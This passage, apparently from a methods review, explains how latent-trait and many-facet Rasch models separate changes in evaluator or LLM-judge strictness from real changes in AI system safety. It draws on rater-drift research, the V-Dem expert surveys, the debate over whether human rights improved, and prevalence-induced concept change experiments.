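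Hosted models can also change or disappear. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used twelve language models to grade student essays, and one provider withdrew its model partway through the study. Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity differed in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The direction of the change varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was much stricter than both.

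Retesting an unchanged system measures the combined effect of new items and a new evaluator. That is enough if the aim is only to compare systems. The tester has to assume that the system is unchanged, including its scaffold and system prompt, and that the new conditions affect it as much as they affect newer systems. The second assumption is doubtful when testers write the new prompts to make the newest model fail. Such prompts may be no harder than the earlier ones for the old system but much harder for the new one.

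Items with stable scoring can also serve as the link. In an agent test, for instance, the same program might check in every round whether the agent deleted a protected file. The tester has to assume that the items have not become easier or harder for other reasons. If a developer had trained its new system on these tasks, the system would do better on them than on other tasks, and using them to set the scale would make all its results look too good.

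Using two links partially checks the assumptions behind them. If the estimated rise in severity is 0.26 from re-scored responses and 0.8 from evaluators common to both rounds, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Agreement is reassuring but not proof, since both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

### Graded ratings of harm

Many evaluators grade harm on a scale instead of marking each response as a pass or a failure. Suppose the grades are 0 for seriously harmful, 1 for harmful, 2 for slightly harmful and 3 for harmless. The many-facet Rasch model gives the log-odds of each grade against the one below it:

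log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − b − s − τₖ

The *threshold* τₖ is how hard it is for a response to get grade k rather than grade k − 1. With θ = 2, b = 0 and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, a rise in severity from 0 to 0.5 has these effects:

| Grade | Share of responses if s = 0 | Share of responses if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: seriously harmful | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 1: harmful | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| 2: slightly harmful | 25.9% | 34.6% |
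| 3: harmless | 70.4% | 57.0% |

If grades 0 and 1 count as failures, the failure rate rises from under 4% to over 8%. But most of the responses that change grade move between "harmless" and "slightly harmful". Graded marks therefore show changes in severity that a pass-or-fail count would miss, and they do so with fewer responses.

Grades still require a link between rounds, because θ and s still appear together at every step. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* lists the usual constraints: the item difficulties sum to zero, the thresholds sum to zero, and the test-takers' abilities follow a normal distribution. These constraints set the zero of the scale only within one analysis, so imposing them on each round separately does not link the rounds.

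*Rating the Raters* shows how to estimate severity on a scale already fixed by human ratings. It used social media comments that people had already rated. The analysis kept the human-derived estimates of how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was, and estimated only the severity and thresholds of nine language models. All nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater. In a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily (a correlation of 0.52). Switching to a more capable judge could therefore lower the reported rate of hateful output even if the systems under test stayed the same. This is only a tendency, as models from the same company often differed widely.

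Using a single severity value also assumes that a stricter evaluator is stricter by the same amount at every step of the scale. A common variant of the model gives each evaluator separate thresholds, so it can describe an evaluator who has become stricter about what counts as harmless but has not changed the standard for serious harm. This variant has more values to estimate, some of them from very few responses, because serious harm is rare in most safety tests.

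Thresholds also show whether evaluators use the grades as intended. They should rise from one grade to the next, so that "strongly agree" requires more than "agree". On questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, *Rating the Raters* found no consistent order in the language models' thresholds. Yet the models agreed closely with one another on the violence question, so agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence that they use the grades as intended.

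The standard model overstates how much adding judges improves the precision of θ. If ten judges score the same 300 responses, the model treats the 3,000 marks as separate evidence and gives a standard error about a third as large as with one judge, even though the system has still produced only 300 responses. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* corrects this by adding a term for each combination of subject and item, which here would mean each system's response to each prompt. If one response is unusually harmful, this term can account for its ten low grades, so they aren't counted as ten separate signs of an unsafe system.

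### Severity that changes during scoring

Severity can also change within a round, since a person who marks responses for several days may become stricter or more lenient. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) reviews extensions of the many-facet model that account for this. The simplest adds one term for each time period, such as a day, to capture changes shared by all evaluators. It cannot capture one evaluator becoming stricter while another becomes more lenient. Other models give each evaluator r a separate severity in each period t, but estimate every period independently. This wastes information, because an evaluator's strictness on Tuesday is usually close to what it was on Monday.

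Uto's own model connects the periods in a chain, where each severity follows a normal distribution around the previous one:

sᵣ,ₜ ~ Normal(sᵣ,ₜ₋₁, σᵣ)

The standard deviation σᵣ measures how much evaluator r drifts. If it is close to zero, the evaluator is stable. The analyst sets a prior for σᵣ, and Uto's default has a median of about 0.14. If many evaluators are likely to drift strongly, Uto recommends a median between about 0.37 and 1.

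A chain with a small σᵣ suits gradual drift but can smooth away a sudden change, such as a provider replacing an LLM judge overnight. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in which experts rate countries' political institutions. When the V-Dem team tried connecting each country's political conditions from year to year, Germany's good postwar ratings pulled up its estimates of freedom from political killings during the Holocaust, although every expert had put those years in the lowest category. The team abandoned the approach.

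Uto's drift model assumes that all the test-takers' abilities come from the same normal distribution, whenever the evaluators marked their work. This is reasonable if the evaluators receive the work in random order. But if the model is applied across safety rounds and each round contains only new systems, the assumption implies that systems are on average equally safe in every round. The model would then tend to attribute a real change in safety to a change in the evaluators' strictness. Mixing responses from different rounds and scoring them in random order would avoid this.

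The order of the responses can matter too. An evaluator who has just read a very harmful response may find the next one mild by comparison. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* lets an evaluator's severity depend on the previous case:

expected shift in severity = ρ × θ of the previous case

If ρ = 0.2, the evaluator is on average 0.8 units stricter after a case with θ = 3 than after one with θ = −1. The model also lets discrimination change smoothly over the session, because evaluators may distinguish good cases from bad ones better after some practice and worse when they are tired. To fit the model, an analyst needs to know the order in which each evaluator saw the cases. An LLM judge that scores each response in a separate call has no previous case to compare with, but one that scores a batch in a single prompt could show the same effect.

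### Items that shift differently from the rest

The models so far mostly give an evaluator one severity for all items, but a new rule often affects only some items. Suppose a test has 500 cybersecurity prompts and 500 fraud prompts, all with b = 0, and a new rule raises severity by 1 for cybersecurity alone. For a system with θ = 3, expected failures would rise from 47 to 83. An analyst who re-scored the stored responses and looked only at the total would estimate that severity rose by 0.60 overall.

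That correction works as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. Suppose the next round has 200 cybersecurity prompts and 800 fraud prompts. The same system would have about 62 failures. After the correction of 0.60, its θ would be 3.32 instead of 3, so it would appear to have improved when only the mix had changed.

In psychometrics, an item has *differential item functioning* (DIF) when it behaves differently for two groups, even among people with the same level of the trait. In safety testing, the groups can be two rounds or two evaluators. *Rating the Raters* tested for DIF by adding a separate severity adjustment for each combination of its ten questions and nine language models. Of the 90 adjustments, 30 were statistically significant, while chance would produce about nine even at a loose 10% threshold. All nine models were more likely to apply the overall "hate speech" label than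 their general severity predicted. Most were less likely than predicted to rate a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide.

The same study also found that a language model's severity varied with the group a comment targeted. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group, severity differed significantly from the model's general level. For example, all nine models labelled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their general severity predicted. The measured failure rate can therefore change when the subjects of the responses change, even if the judge stays the same.

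Severity can depend on the quality of the response as well as its subject. Sunkavalli found that, on average, LLM judges gave the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points more than the human graders did, and gave the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because an essay with a very low human score is more likely than most to have been scored too low by chance, so almost any second grader would score it higher.

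To check, Sunkavalli turned to English essays that two people had graded, using one person's grades to sort the essays by quality and comparing the LLM judges' scores with the other's. The judges still narrowed the range of scores on two of the four essay sets, but they did not narrow it on the third and widened it on the fourth. A constant correction would therefore work on some material but not on others. In a safety test, a correction based on an old system's worst answers might be the wrong size for a new system's mostly good ones.

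Tests for DIF face a circular problem. To find the items that shifted, an analyst first has to put both rounds on one scale. *Anchor Point Selection* explains that researchers usually do this with a set of anchor items. But the anchor items must not have shifted. If some did, Chen and colleagues warn, the test will flag too many items that didn't shift and miss more of those that did.

One common solution is *item purification*. The analyst removes from the anchor set any items that seem to have shifted, then tests again and repeats. Chen and colleagues object that the p-values from this procedure are unreliable, because the analyst uses the same data to choose the anchor items and to test the others. When many items have shifted, they can also mask one another's shifts or make unshifted items seem to have shifted.

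Chen and colleagues propose a method that does not require a known anchor set. Among explanations that fit the data equally well, it chooses the one with the smallest total item shift. Suppose a new rule makes the evaluator stricter by 1 unit on two items out of ten, and the systems have not changed. The total shift is then 2. The data would fit equally well if the systems had become less safe by 1 unit and the evaluator had become more lenient by 1 unit on the other eight items, but the total shift would be 8, so the method chooses the true explanation. For items with equal discrimination, Chen and colleagues prove that the method works whenever more than half the items have not shifted.

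If the new rule instead affects six of the ten items, the true explanation has total shifts of 6 and the false one only 4, so the method selects the false one, that the systems became less safe. If the rule affects all ten items equally, the method finds no shifted items and attributes the whole change to the systems. Chen and colleagues defend the majority assumption for school exams, where experts review a few faulty questions and remove them. That assumption is much less plausible for safety tests after a general tightening of the standard, which is when testers most need the correction. Tests for shifted items are good for finding items that depart from the general pattern, but not for determining what caused it.

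Two evaluators with the same average severity may still not be good substitutes for each other. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted the many-facet model separately to human and LLM ratings of 1,600 text summaries on four qualities, such as fluency. For each quality of each summary, it measured how far the ratings departed from each fitted model's predictions. Large departures mark cases that the evaluators find hard to judge consistently. Across the 6,400 combinations of summary and quality, these departures correlated at only 0.145 between humans and LLMs. The two groups therefore had trouble with different cases, and correcting for severity cannot fix this kind of disagreement. The LLM judges struggled most with whether a summary was factually consistent with its source.

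### When few evaluators overlap

V-Dem has had to compare the strictness of experts who seldom rate the same countries. More than 4,200 experts have contributed ratings, usually about five for each country and year. Experts on the same country mostly cover the same long period, so V-Dem's model can easily estimate how strict they are relative to one another. But most experts rate only one country, so if a country gets low ratings, its experts may be strict or the country may really be worse. Likewise, if each evaluation round has its own evaluator, a round with more failures may have had a stricter evaluator or a less safe system.

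Pemstein and colleagues write that no statistical test can certify that the countries are on one scale. They noticed the problem because some results were implausible. With a standard prior centred on zero, countries with too little overlap drifted towards the middle of the scale, even when their experts had given them nearly perfect ratings. For example, the Netherlands' estimate for freedom from political killings fell in 2013–2014, the only period in which all the Dutch experts agreed that the country was free of such killings.

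The team now centres the prior for each country and year on the average of the experts' original ratings. This produces more sensible results, but it starts by assuming that all the experts are equally strict. The data can correct that assumption only where there is enough overlap. For a country with very little overlap, the model mostly returns the experts' average, with little adjustment for how strict they are. Someone reading only the final estimates could easily assume that the model had adjusted for strictness everywhere.

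Sparse overlap also makes it harder to choose a model. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, simulated ratings using V-Dem's real pattern of who rated what. They compared models that give each expert a constant shift with models that give each expert separate thresholds. Separate thresholds did better when the experts differed modestly but worse when they differed a lot. They are closer to how experts probably behave, but estimating them takes more data than a sparse set of ratings may provide.

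On the real ratings, the six models gave similar results, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. This could mean that the experts largely agreed, but Marquardt and Pemstein also suggest that there may have been too little overlap for any of the models to correct much. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a correction has worked.

V-Dem has added overlap in several ways. Some experts rate a second country over a long period, and others rate several countries for a single year. Since 2016, the project has also asked experts to rate *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary cases. Everyone can rate these because they require no knowledge of a particular country. The team writes them to fall near the boundaries between grades, where differences in strictness show most clearly. Good vignettes are difficult to write, and in 2018 the team replaced about a fifth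 of them because experts had ranked them inconsistently. *Evaluating and Improving Item Response Theory Models for Cross-National Expert Surveys* develops search algorithms to find the additional ratings that would do most to connect the scales.

Turnover among the experts created another gap. Almost all the original experts had rated the full period from 1900 to 2012, but for several years their replacements rated only 2005 onwards. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that a country's score could then change because its experts had changed, even if conditions in the country had not. V-Dem now asks new experts to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. Their ratings for recent years have since been closer to those of the original experts, apparently because they judge the present against a wider range of cases. AI testers who replace a judge could have the new one score samples from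 every earlier round. An LLM judge can do this at far less cost than a country expert.

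## Historical records: the dispute over whether human rights have improved

Political scientists who track human rights have less overlap in their data than V-Dem does. Most of their evidence comes from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, and neither organisation revises old reports when new facts emerge or its standard changes. Average scores based on these reports barely changed for about 35 years. Fariss argues that the monitors became stricter over that time and that this hid a real improvement. This argument relies on a latent-trait model that lets the standard change from year to year, and critics have examined that model closely.

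### How reports became scores

The scores concern *physical integrity rights*, which governments violate when they imprison, torture, kill or "disappear" people for political reasons. Two academic projects supply most of the scores. The Political Terror Scale grades each country every year from 1 (little or no abuse) to 5 (widespread abuse), with separate grades based on the Amnesty and State Department reports. CIRI, named after its founders David Cingranelli and David Richards, grades torture, political imprisonment, extrajudicial killing and disappearance separately, each from 0 (frequent abuse) to 2 (none).

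Here a country corresponds to an AI system and a year to an evaluation round. Each graded abuse is an item, and θ is the country's respect for physical integrity rights. The monitors who write the reports and the academics who grade them together make up the evaluator.

The flat averages were puzzling because democracy had spread and outside scrutiny had grown over the same decades. Fariss points to changes in what the monitors looked for. In the 1960s and 1970s, Amnesty International concentrated on political prisoners. State agents in Guatemala often made opponents disappear in those years, but Amnesty did not document the practice until 1976. The State Department's reports on Guatemala also grew enormously:

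| | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on torture | 329 | 562 | 3,669 |
| Words in whole report | 3,930 | 5,768 | 32,064 |
| CIRI torture grade | 0 (frequent) | 1 (some) | 0 (frequent) |

According to these grades, torture in Guatemala had eased by 1991 but was as bad in 2001 as in 1981, with a grade of 0 in both years. However, the academics who graded the 2001 report had eleven times as much text about torture as those who graded the 1981 report. Fariss suggests that the worse grade in 2001 than in 1991 may reflect fuller information, more local organisations or a stricter standard. The word counts do not rule out a real increase in torture, so the example shows only that the two grades of 0 may not mean the same thing.

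### Fixed and moving items

Fariss combined 13 items covering 9,267 country-years (one country in one year) from 1949 to 2010. Eight are grades based on the monitors' reports. The other five are event records, which show whether a country had a genocide, mass repression, political executions or a similar extreme event in a given year. Fariss treats the event records as a consistent baseline because researchers update them when historians, journalists or truth commissions find new evidence, and because a massacre is harder to overlook than torture in a police cell.

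The model estimates the chance that a country gets each grade on an item. Let F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), let a be the item's discrimination, and number the grades from worst to best. The *cut point* cₖ marks the boundary between grade k and the next grade up. For an item based on the reports, the cut points can differ in each year t:

P(grade k in year t) = F(cₖ,ₜ − aθ) − F(cₖ₋₁,ₜ − aθ)

For an event record, they stay the same in every year:

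P(grade k in year t) = F(cₖ − aθ) − F(cₖ₋₁ − aθ)

The second term is 0 for the worst grade, and the first term is 1 for the best grade. Fariss calls this the *dynamic standard model* and compares it with a *constant standard model*, in which no item's cut points can change.

Suppose the torture item has a = 1 and cut points of −1 and 1. A country with θ = 1 then has a 12% chance of the grade for frequent torture and a 50% chance of the grade for none. If both cut points rise by 1, the chance of the worst grade rises to 27% and the chance of the best grade falls to 27%, although the country has not changed. This rise acts like an increase in severity that affects only this item.

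The fixed cut points make it possible to tell a stricter standard from a worse country. Suppose that every country has θ = 0 in an early period, when 4.7% of countries have a mass killing in any year and 26.9% get the worst torture grade. In a later period, only 1.8% have a mass killing, but 26.9% still get the worst torture grade. With a = 1 for both items, the log-odds of a mass killing have fallen from −3 to −4. The cut point for mass killings is fixed, so θ must have risen from 0 to 1. If the standard for torture had stayed the same, fewer countries would have received the worst torture grade. The share did not change, so in the model the cut point for torture must also have risen by 1.

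The constant standard model cannot explain the data this way. If both cut points keep their early values, the fall in killings suggests that θ rose by 1, while the torture grades suggest that it did not rise. The rise that best fits both is only 0.13. The torture grades affect this estimate more because they are less one-sided and so more informative.

In the real data, the constant standard model shows almost no trend. The dynamic standard model shows human rights getting worse until the 1970s and then improving until 2010. It also shows that the standard became stricter for six of the eight items based on the reports. The exceptions were CIRI's political imprisonment grade and a separate measure of torture that covers only 1995–2005. Fariss finds the result for imprisonment encouraging, because Amnesty had worked on political prisoners from the start and so had less reason to change how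 it reported on them.

The five event records provide a thin baseline because only one of them, a list of genocides and mass political killings from 1956 to 2010, covers both the Cold War and the years after it. Three of the others end in the 1980s, and one begins in 1989. To connect the two periods, the model also relies on a prior that keeps each country's θ close to its value in the previous year. The earliest grades based on reports date from 1976, so the estimates for the first 27 years depend entirely on a few yes-or-no records.

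### Does a better fit show a stricter standard?

The dynamic standard model fits the data better than the constant one. Fariss compares the models with the deviance information criterion, a measure that penalises complexity and gives lower values to better models. The dynamic model scores 53,706 and the constant model 55,027, a difference of 1,321. Statisticians usually regard a difference of more than 10 as substantial. The dynamic model also predicts the event records much better.

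However, the better fit shows only that the report grades and the event records did not move together. This would happen if the standard became stricter, but also if governments stopped committing massacres and kept torturing people. In the simple example, mass killings became rarer while torture grades stayed the same, which would also happen if neither torture nor the standard for grading it had changed.

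Fariss argues that if the flat trend were real, the compilers of the event records must have become more and more lenient, which is unlikely because they keep correcting their data. This argument assumes that mass killings and lesser abuses reflect one underlying trait. If they do not, the event records could be accurate and torture could still be as common as before. Governments do sometimes replace one abuse with another. Fariss cites the Philippines, where the authorities began making opponents disappear to avoid public scrutiny of other violations.

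Fariss also tried versions of the model that let different abuses in the same country and year depend on one another, and found the same upward trend. This makes the result less sensitive to how abuses cluster within a year, but it does not show that torture and mass killings declined together over several decades.

The choice of model can reverse other findings. Earlier studies had found that countries that ratified the UN Convention Against Torture tended to respect physical integrity rights less than other countries. Fariss found the same negative relationship with the constant standard scores, but a positive one with the dynamic standard scores. The positive estimate was weak, because an estimate at least that far from zero would occur by chance nearly 10% of the time if there were no relationship. The difference between the two estimates was much clearer. More countries ratify the treaty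 over time, so a measure that rises over time tends to make ratification look better.

### The random-data test

In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) tested how much the lesser abuses contributed to the upward trend. They replaced all the grades for abuses such as torture and political imprisonment with random numbers, reran the dynamic standard model and got an identical trend. *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* describes several ways of generating the numbers. One made every grade equally likely, while another kept each country's real mix of grades but assigned them to years at random. All the methods produced similar improvement, as did a model that used only the five event records.

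In the simple example, if random numbers replace the torture grades, the share of countries with a mass killing still falls from 4.7% to 1.8%, and the fixed cut point still forces θ up by 1. The torture cut points can move each year, so they absorb any change in the random numbers. Real torture grades therefore have no more influence on the average trend than random ones. The real grades can still help to rank countries within a year, because the same cut points apply to every country that year.

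Cingranelli and Filippov also extended the data to 2050 by repeating the pattern of mass killings from a past decade and using random numbers for lesser abuses. The model showed strong improvement when they repeated the pattern of 2001–2010, steady improvement with 1991–2000, and none with 1981–1990. In this model, even a large future rise or fall in torture would hardly affect the average trend.

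The random-data test is a serious objection to reading the trend as evidence about torture or imprisonment, but it does not show that the trend is wrong. The test would give the same result if monitors really had become stricter while all abuses declined. The trend is informative about torture only to the extent that torture and mass killings have declined together, which is an assumption of the model.

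In *Supplementary Appendix*, Fariss denies that the model gives extra weight to mass killings. An item's weight normally means its discrimination, which is how well it separates better from worse countries. Fariss shows that, on average, each item's discrimination is almost the same whether or not the standard can change. That answers the claim about weights, but the random-data test concerns the trend over time. An item with ordinary discrimination can determine the whole trend if its cut points are fixed and those of the other items are free to change.

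Cingranelli and Filippov also ask why a mass killing in Myanmar should affect Denmark's score. Fariss replies that any comparison of countries needs evidence from all of them. This is a fair defence of comparing the two countries, but the trend raises a different problem. If mass killings become rarer in countries like Myanmar, their θ values rise. If their torture grades stay the same, the model estimates that the standard for torture has become stricter everywhere. Denmark's unchanged torture grade then counts as better than before, so changes in other countries make Denmark appear to have improved.

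Scores that depend on a few yes-or-no records can also be odd for single countries, because each record has a large effect. The 2014 model gave the United States a surprisingly low score for 1953. Fariss explains that two event records marked the country as repressive that year, one for political killings in the South and the other for the government's execution of two Soviet spies. Fariss later added three items to the model, including a record of mass killings from 1946 to 2015, and the updated score for 1953 is less surprising.

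### A scale that resets every year

Cingranelli and Filippov then relaxed the model so that all the items could have a similar influence on the scores, and the improvement disappeared. Whether this is direct evidence against Fariss depends on how they changed the model. Their version lets the difficulty of every item, including the event records, vary by year.

In reply, *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (Fariss, 2019) defends the original conclusion. Its appendix explains that when every difficulty can vary, nothing connects one year to the next. The same ambiguity affects any set of unlinked rounds. To produce estimates, the model centres the countries' θ values on zero in every year, which would hide any general improvement or decline, as would recalibrating safety items in every round.

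Fariss compares average scores before 1990 with those from 1990 onwards. The gap is 0.46 in the model with fixed event records, 0.06 in the constant standard model and 0.05 in the model with all difficulties free. Fariss attributes the small gap in the last model to countries that joined the data later and tended to have better grades. The last two gaps are similar by coincidence, because the model with all difficulties free, unlike the constant standard model, cannot show a trend.

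Fariss is right that a model which sets the average to zero each year provides no evidence that human rights failed to improve. But the random-data test does not depend on that model, so it remains valid. It shows that the upward trend comes from the event records, and the reply does not show that the lesser abuses followed the same trend.

Some evidence outside the event records does favour Fariss. CIRI's political imprisonment grades improved over time, and their cut points did not drift in the dynamic standard model. At least one common abuse therefore became rarer, roughly in line with mass killings. The later version of the model holds the cut points for imprisonment fixed, so its baseline includes more than extreme violence.

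Other grades are hard to believe if the standard never changed. CIRI gives Sweden in 2011 the same torture grade as Guatemala in 1983. Fariss also points out that if the standard had stayed constant, the grades would imply that respect for human rights in democracies has declined since the early 1980s, which seems unlikely. The argument about democracies is weaker than it seems, because many countries became democracies during that time. If the new democracies had worse records than the old ones, the average would fall even if no country got worse.

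The critics later took a less sweeping position. *Path dependence and human rights improvement* (Cingranelli and Filippov, 2020) divides countries into those where human rights are improving, which are a minority, and those where they are not. A single global average could hide such a split. The split would also make it risky to use some countries' progress to set the standard for all of them.

Mass killings became less frequent. The monitors also came to write longer reports about a wider range of abuses, which plausibly made the grades harsher. The size of the decline in torture remains uncertain because the estimate depends mainly on records of other crimes.

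### Did the reports change, or the way people graded them?

A standard can change in reporting, when monitors gather evidence and write their reports, or in coding, when academics later turn those reports into grades. Fariss holds that the important change was in reporting and that the critics focused too much on coding. Researchers could correct the scores for a change in coding by grading all the old reports again, but this would not correct for a change in reporting, because the missing abuses were never in the text.

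Researchers working with the Political Terror Scale's own coders looked for both kinds of change. They first trained 29 text classifiers, ranging from simple word-counting methods to neural networks, to predict a country's grade from the words in its report. They trained one version of each classifier on the reports from 1977–1986, another on those from 1978–1987, and so on through 26 ten-year windows. They tested every version on the same later reports, which for the Political Terror Scale came from 2012–2016.

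Classifiers trained on recent reports did better than those trained on old ones, with accuracy rising by 20 to 30 per cent from the earliest window to the latest. If the relationship between words and grades had stayed the same, they should have done equally well. The classifiers trained on the oldest reports also graded the new reports more mildly than the human coders did. The researchers concluded that the standard had become stricter.

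There is strong evidence that the relationship changed, but weaker evidence that the standard became stricter. A classifier trained on reports from the 1970s and 1980s will not have learned words that became common later. When a text contains few words it has learned, a classifier tends to predict the grades that were most common in its training data. If those were mild, its predictions will be too mild, whether or not the standard changed. The researchers considered a change of style unlikely because the official reports have a stable structure, but they also found that the sections on torture and detention had gained many more subheadings.

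The results for CIRI's separate grades seem to contradict Fariss. Accuracy rose by 25 to 40 per cent for torture and political imprisonment but hardly changed for killings and disappearances. The dynamic standard model had shown no drift for imprisonment and clear drift for killings and disappearances. Both methods showed a change only for torture.

Both methods could be right because they measure different relationships. The dynamic standard model compares grades with the event records, while the classifiers compare grades with the text. Suppose monitors discovered more killings than before but described them in the same words. Coders would give worse grades, so the model would estimate a stricter standard, but the classifiers would detect no change because coders still gave the same words the same grades. For imprisonment, the reports may have used new language without becoming harsher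 overall. Even so, the classifiers' result is a reason to be cautious about using imprisonment as a fixed item.

The researchers then tested the coders directly. In 2016, while grading the State Department's reports for 2015, the Political Terror Scale team also graded about 200 reports from 2005 that earlier coders had graded in 2006. The researchers removed dates and other clues to the year from both sets and assigned each report to three coders at random. The coders knew they were taking part in an experiment but not what it was for.

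More than two-thirds of the 2005 reports got the same grade both times. Of the rest, 38 got a milder grade in 2016 and 21 got a harsher one. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the average grades, but their test treated the two sets of grades as separate samples, although both came from the same reports. Counting the changes is a more sensitive test. If milder and harsher changes were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 21 would occur only about 4% of the time. The coders may therefore have become slightly more lenient, which could not explain harsher scores.

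The researchers found no sign of stricter coding and concluded that the change most likely came from the reporting. This is convincing for the years between 2006 and 2016. But Fariss finds that the cut points for the Political Terror Scale's State Department grades stopped drifting around 2002, so the experiment covers a period with little drift to explain. The main drift happened earlier, and coders in the 1980s may have applied the written rules differently from coders in 2006. The researchers considered using reports from the 1980s or 1990s but feared that the style and references to events such as the Cold War would reveal the reports' age.

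### Choosing the fixed items for AI systems

AI evaluations can also have two stages, in which one program summarises what an agent did and an LLM judge grades the summary. If the summariser starts to include more of the agent's mistakes, recorded failures will rise even though the judge has not changed. Regrading the old summaries would not reveal this, just as regrading the 2005 reports could not show whether the monitors had missed abuses. The tester would have to run the new summariser on the agent's original records.

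Testers who fit a latent-trait model also have to decide which items keep the same difficulty from round to round. They could choose blatant failures, such as deleting a protected file, which are easier to score consistently than subtle ones, such as giving too much help with fraud. But developers may also find blatant failures easier to remove through training, so progress on them may be weak evidence of progress on the rest.

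Suppose that blatant failures fall from 4.7% to 1.8% between two rounds while subtle ones stay at 26.9%, the same figures as for mass killings and torture. Both kinds of item have a = 1, and the tester uses equal numbers of each. The estimated change in safety depends on which items the tester holds fixed:

| Items held fixed | Change in θ | What the model concludes about the other items |
|---|---|---|
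| Blatant only | +1.00 | The standard for subtle failures became stricter by 1 |
| Subtle only | 0 | Blatant failures became easier to avoid by 1 |
| Both | +0.13 | No difficulty changed |
| Neither | Cannot be estimated | The whole scale could have moved |

The first two rows fit the failure rates equally well, so a statistical test on these data cannot distinguish them. The tester needs evidence from outside the model, such as the new judge's scores for stored responses to the subtle items. Without it, the tester could publish both estimates and report that the system became safer by between 0 and 1 unit, depending on whether the judge became stricter.

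A system that never fails on the fixed items could, like Denmark, appear to improve only because other systems stopped failing on them. Before reporting such an improvement, a tester should rerun the analysis without those other systems and check whether the improvement remains.

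## Experiments: scoring the same material again

In 2016, the Political Terror Scale team regraded its 2005 reports. The text was the same, so any shift in the grades came from the coders. Other researchers have used this design in experiments, keeping the material fixed and changing either who scores it or when.

Evaluators are inconsistent, so some marks will change even when the standard does not. The evidence for a new standard is therefore the direction of the changes rather than their number. In the Political Terror Scale experiment, for example, 38 grades were milder and 21 were harsher.

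### When bad cases become rare

People can become stricter simply because they see fewer bad cases. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and pressed one key for "blue" and another for "not blue". For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards.

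The researchers then compared answers to the same colours in the first 200 and the last 200 trials. Students who saw a steady share of blue dots judged each colour almost exactly as before. Students who saw blue dots become rare called more of the in-between colours blue. Six further studies varied the task:

| Study | Participants | What the researchers did | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
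| 1 | 21 | Made blue dots rarer | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | Also warned people that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | Asked some people to stay consistent and offered some of them a bonus for it | Widened in every group |
| 4 | 37 | Made blue dots rarer suddenly for some people | Widened about as much as with a gradual change |
| 5 | 22 | Made blue dots more common | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Made threatening faces rarer | Widened |
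| 7 | 84 | Made unethical research proposals rarer | Widened |

In the third study, a $10 bonus for each of the five most consistent people reduced the shift but did not remove it. The instruction to stay consistent did not reduce the shift on its own. In the sixth study, people saw 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat.

Of these tasks, judging research proposals is the closest to safety evaluation. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals, which other people had already rated for acceptability. One ambiguous proposal was to give volunteers a plant that causes itching but describe it as a remedy for itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. For this task, the researchers compared proposals with similar ratings,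 which is a looser test than showing the same colour twice.

A similar shift could hide progress in AI safety. Suppose a round of 1,000 responses contains 100 clear failures and 100 borderline responses. The evaluator fails all the clear ones and 20 of the borderline ones, 120 in total. The developer then fixes most of the clear failures, so the next round has 20 clear failures and another 100 borderline responses. Under the old standard, the total would fall to 40. If the evaluator now fails 60 of the borderline responses, the total falls only to 80, which hides half the improvement. The experiments support the direction of this shift, but its size here is invented. Safety evaluators also usually have written rules, which the students did not, and rules may limit the shift.

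Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. When the researchers told people after each trial whether they were right, the category of blue narrowed as blue dots became rare. Without feedback it widened, as before. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep answering "no" and compensate by answering "yes" more often, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about answering "yes". In earlier baggage-screening studies, people missed more guns and knives when these were rare.

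A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had just done the task with feedback did not widen the category. Telling evaluators the right answers may therefore not keep their standard constant, and could make them miss failures. A more promising approach is to mix clear failures from earlier rounds into each new batch, so that evaluators always see about the same share of them. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, people who saw a steady share did not change their standard.

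### Criteria that change during grading

An LLM judge that scores each response separately is not affected by a falling share of failures, but people write its instructions, and their criteria can change as they read responses. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied nine developers as they built automatic checks for a language model's output. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people, places or organisations from each of 100 tweets. The developers marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen selected the checks that best matched their marks. The developers had up to 40 minutes and described their thinking aloud.

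Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two developers at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to loosen the standard and require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. One developer twice failed an output only to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad, so steady marks may not reflect a developer's actual judgment.

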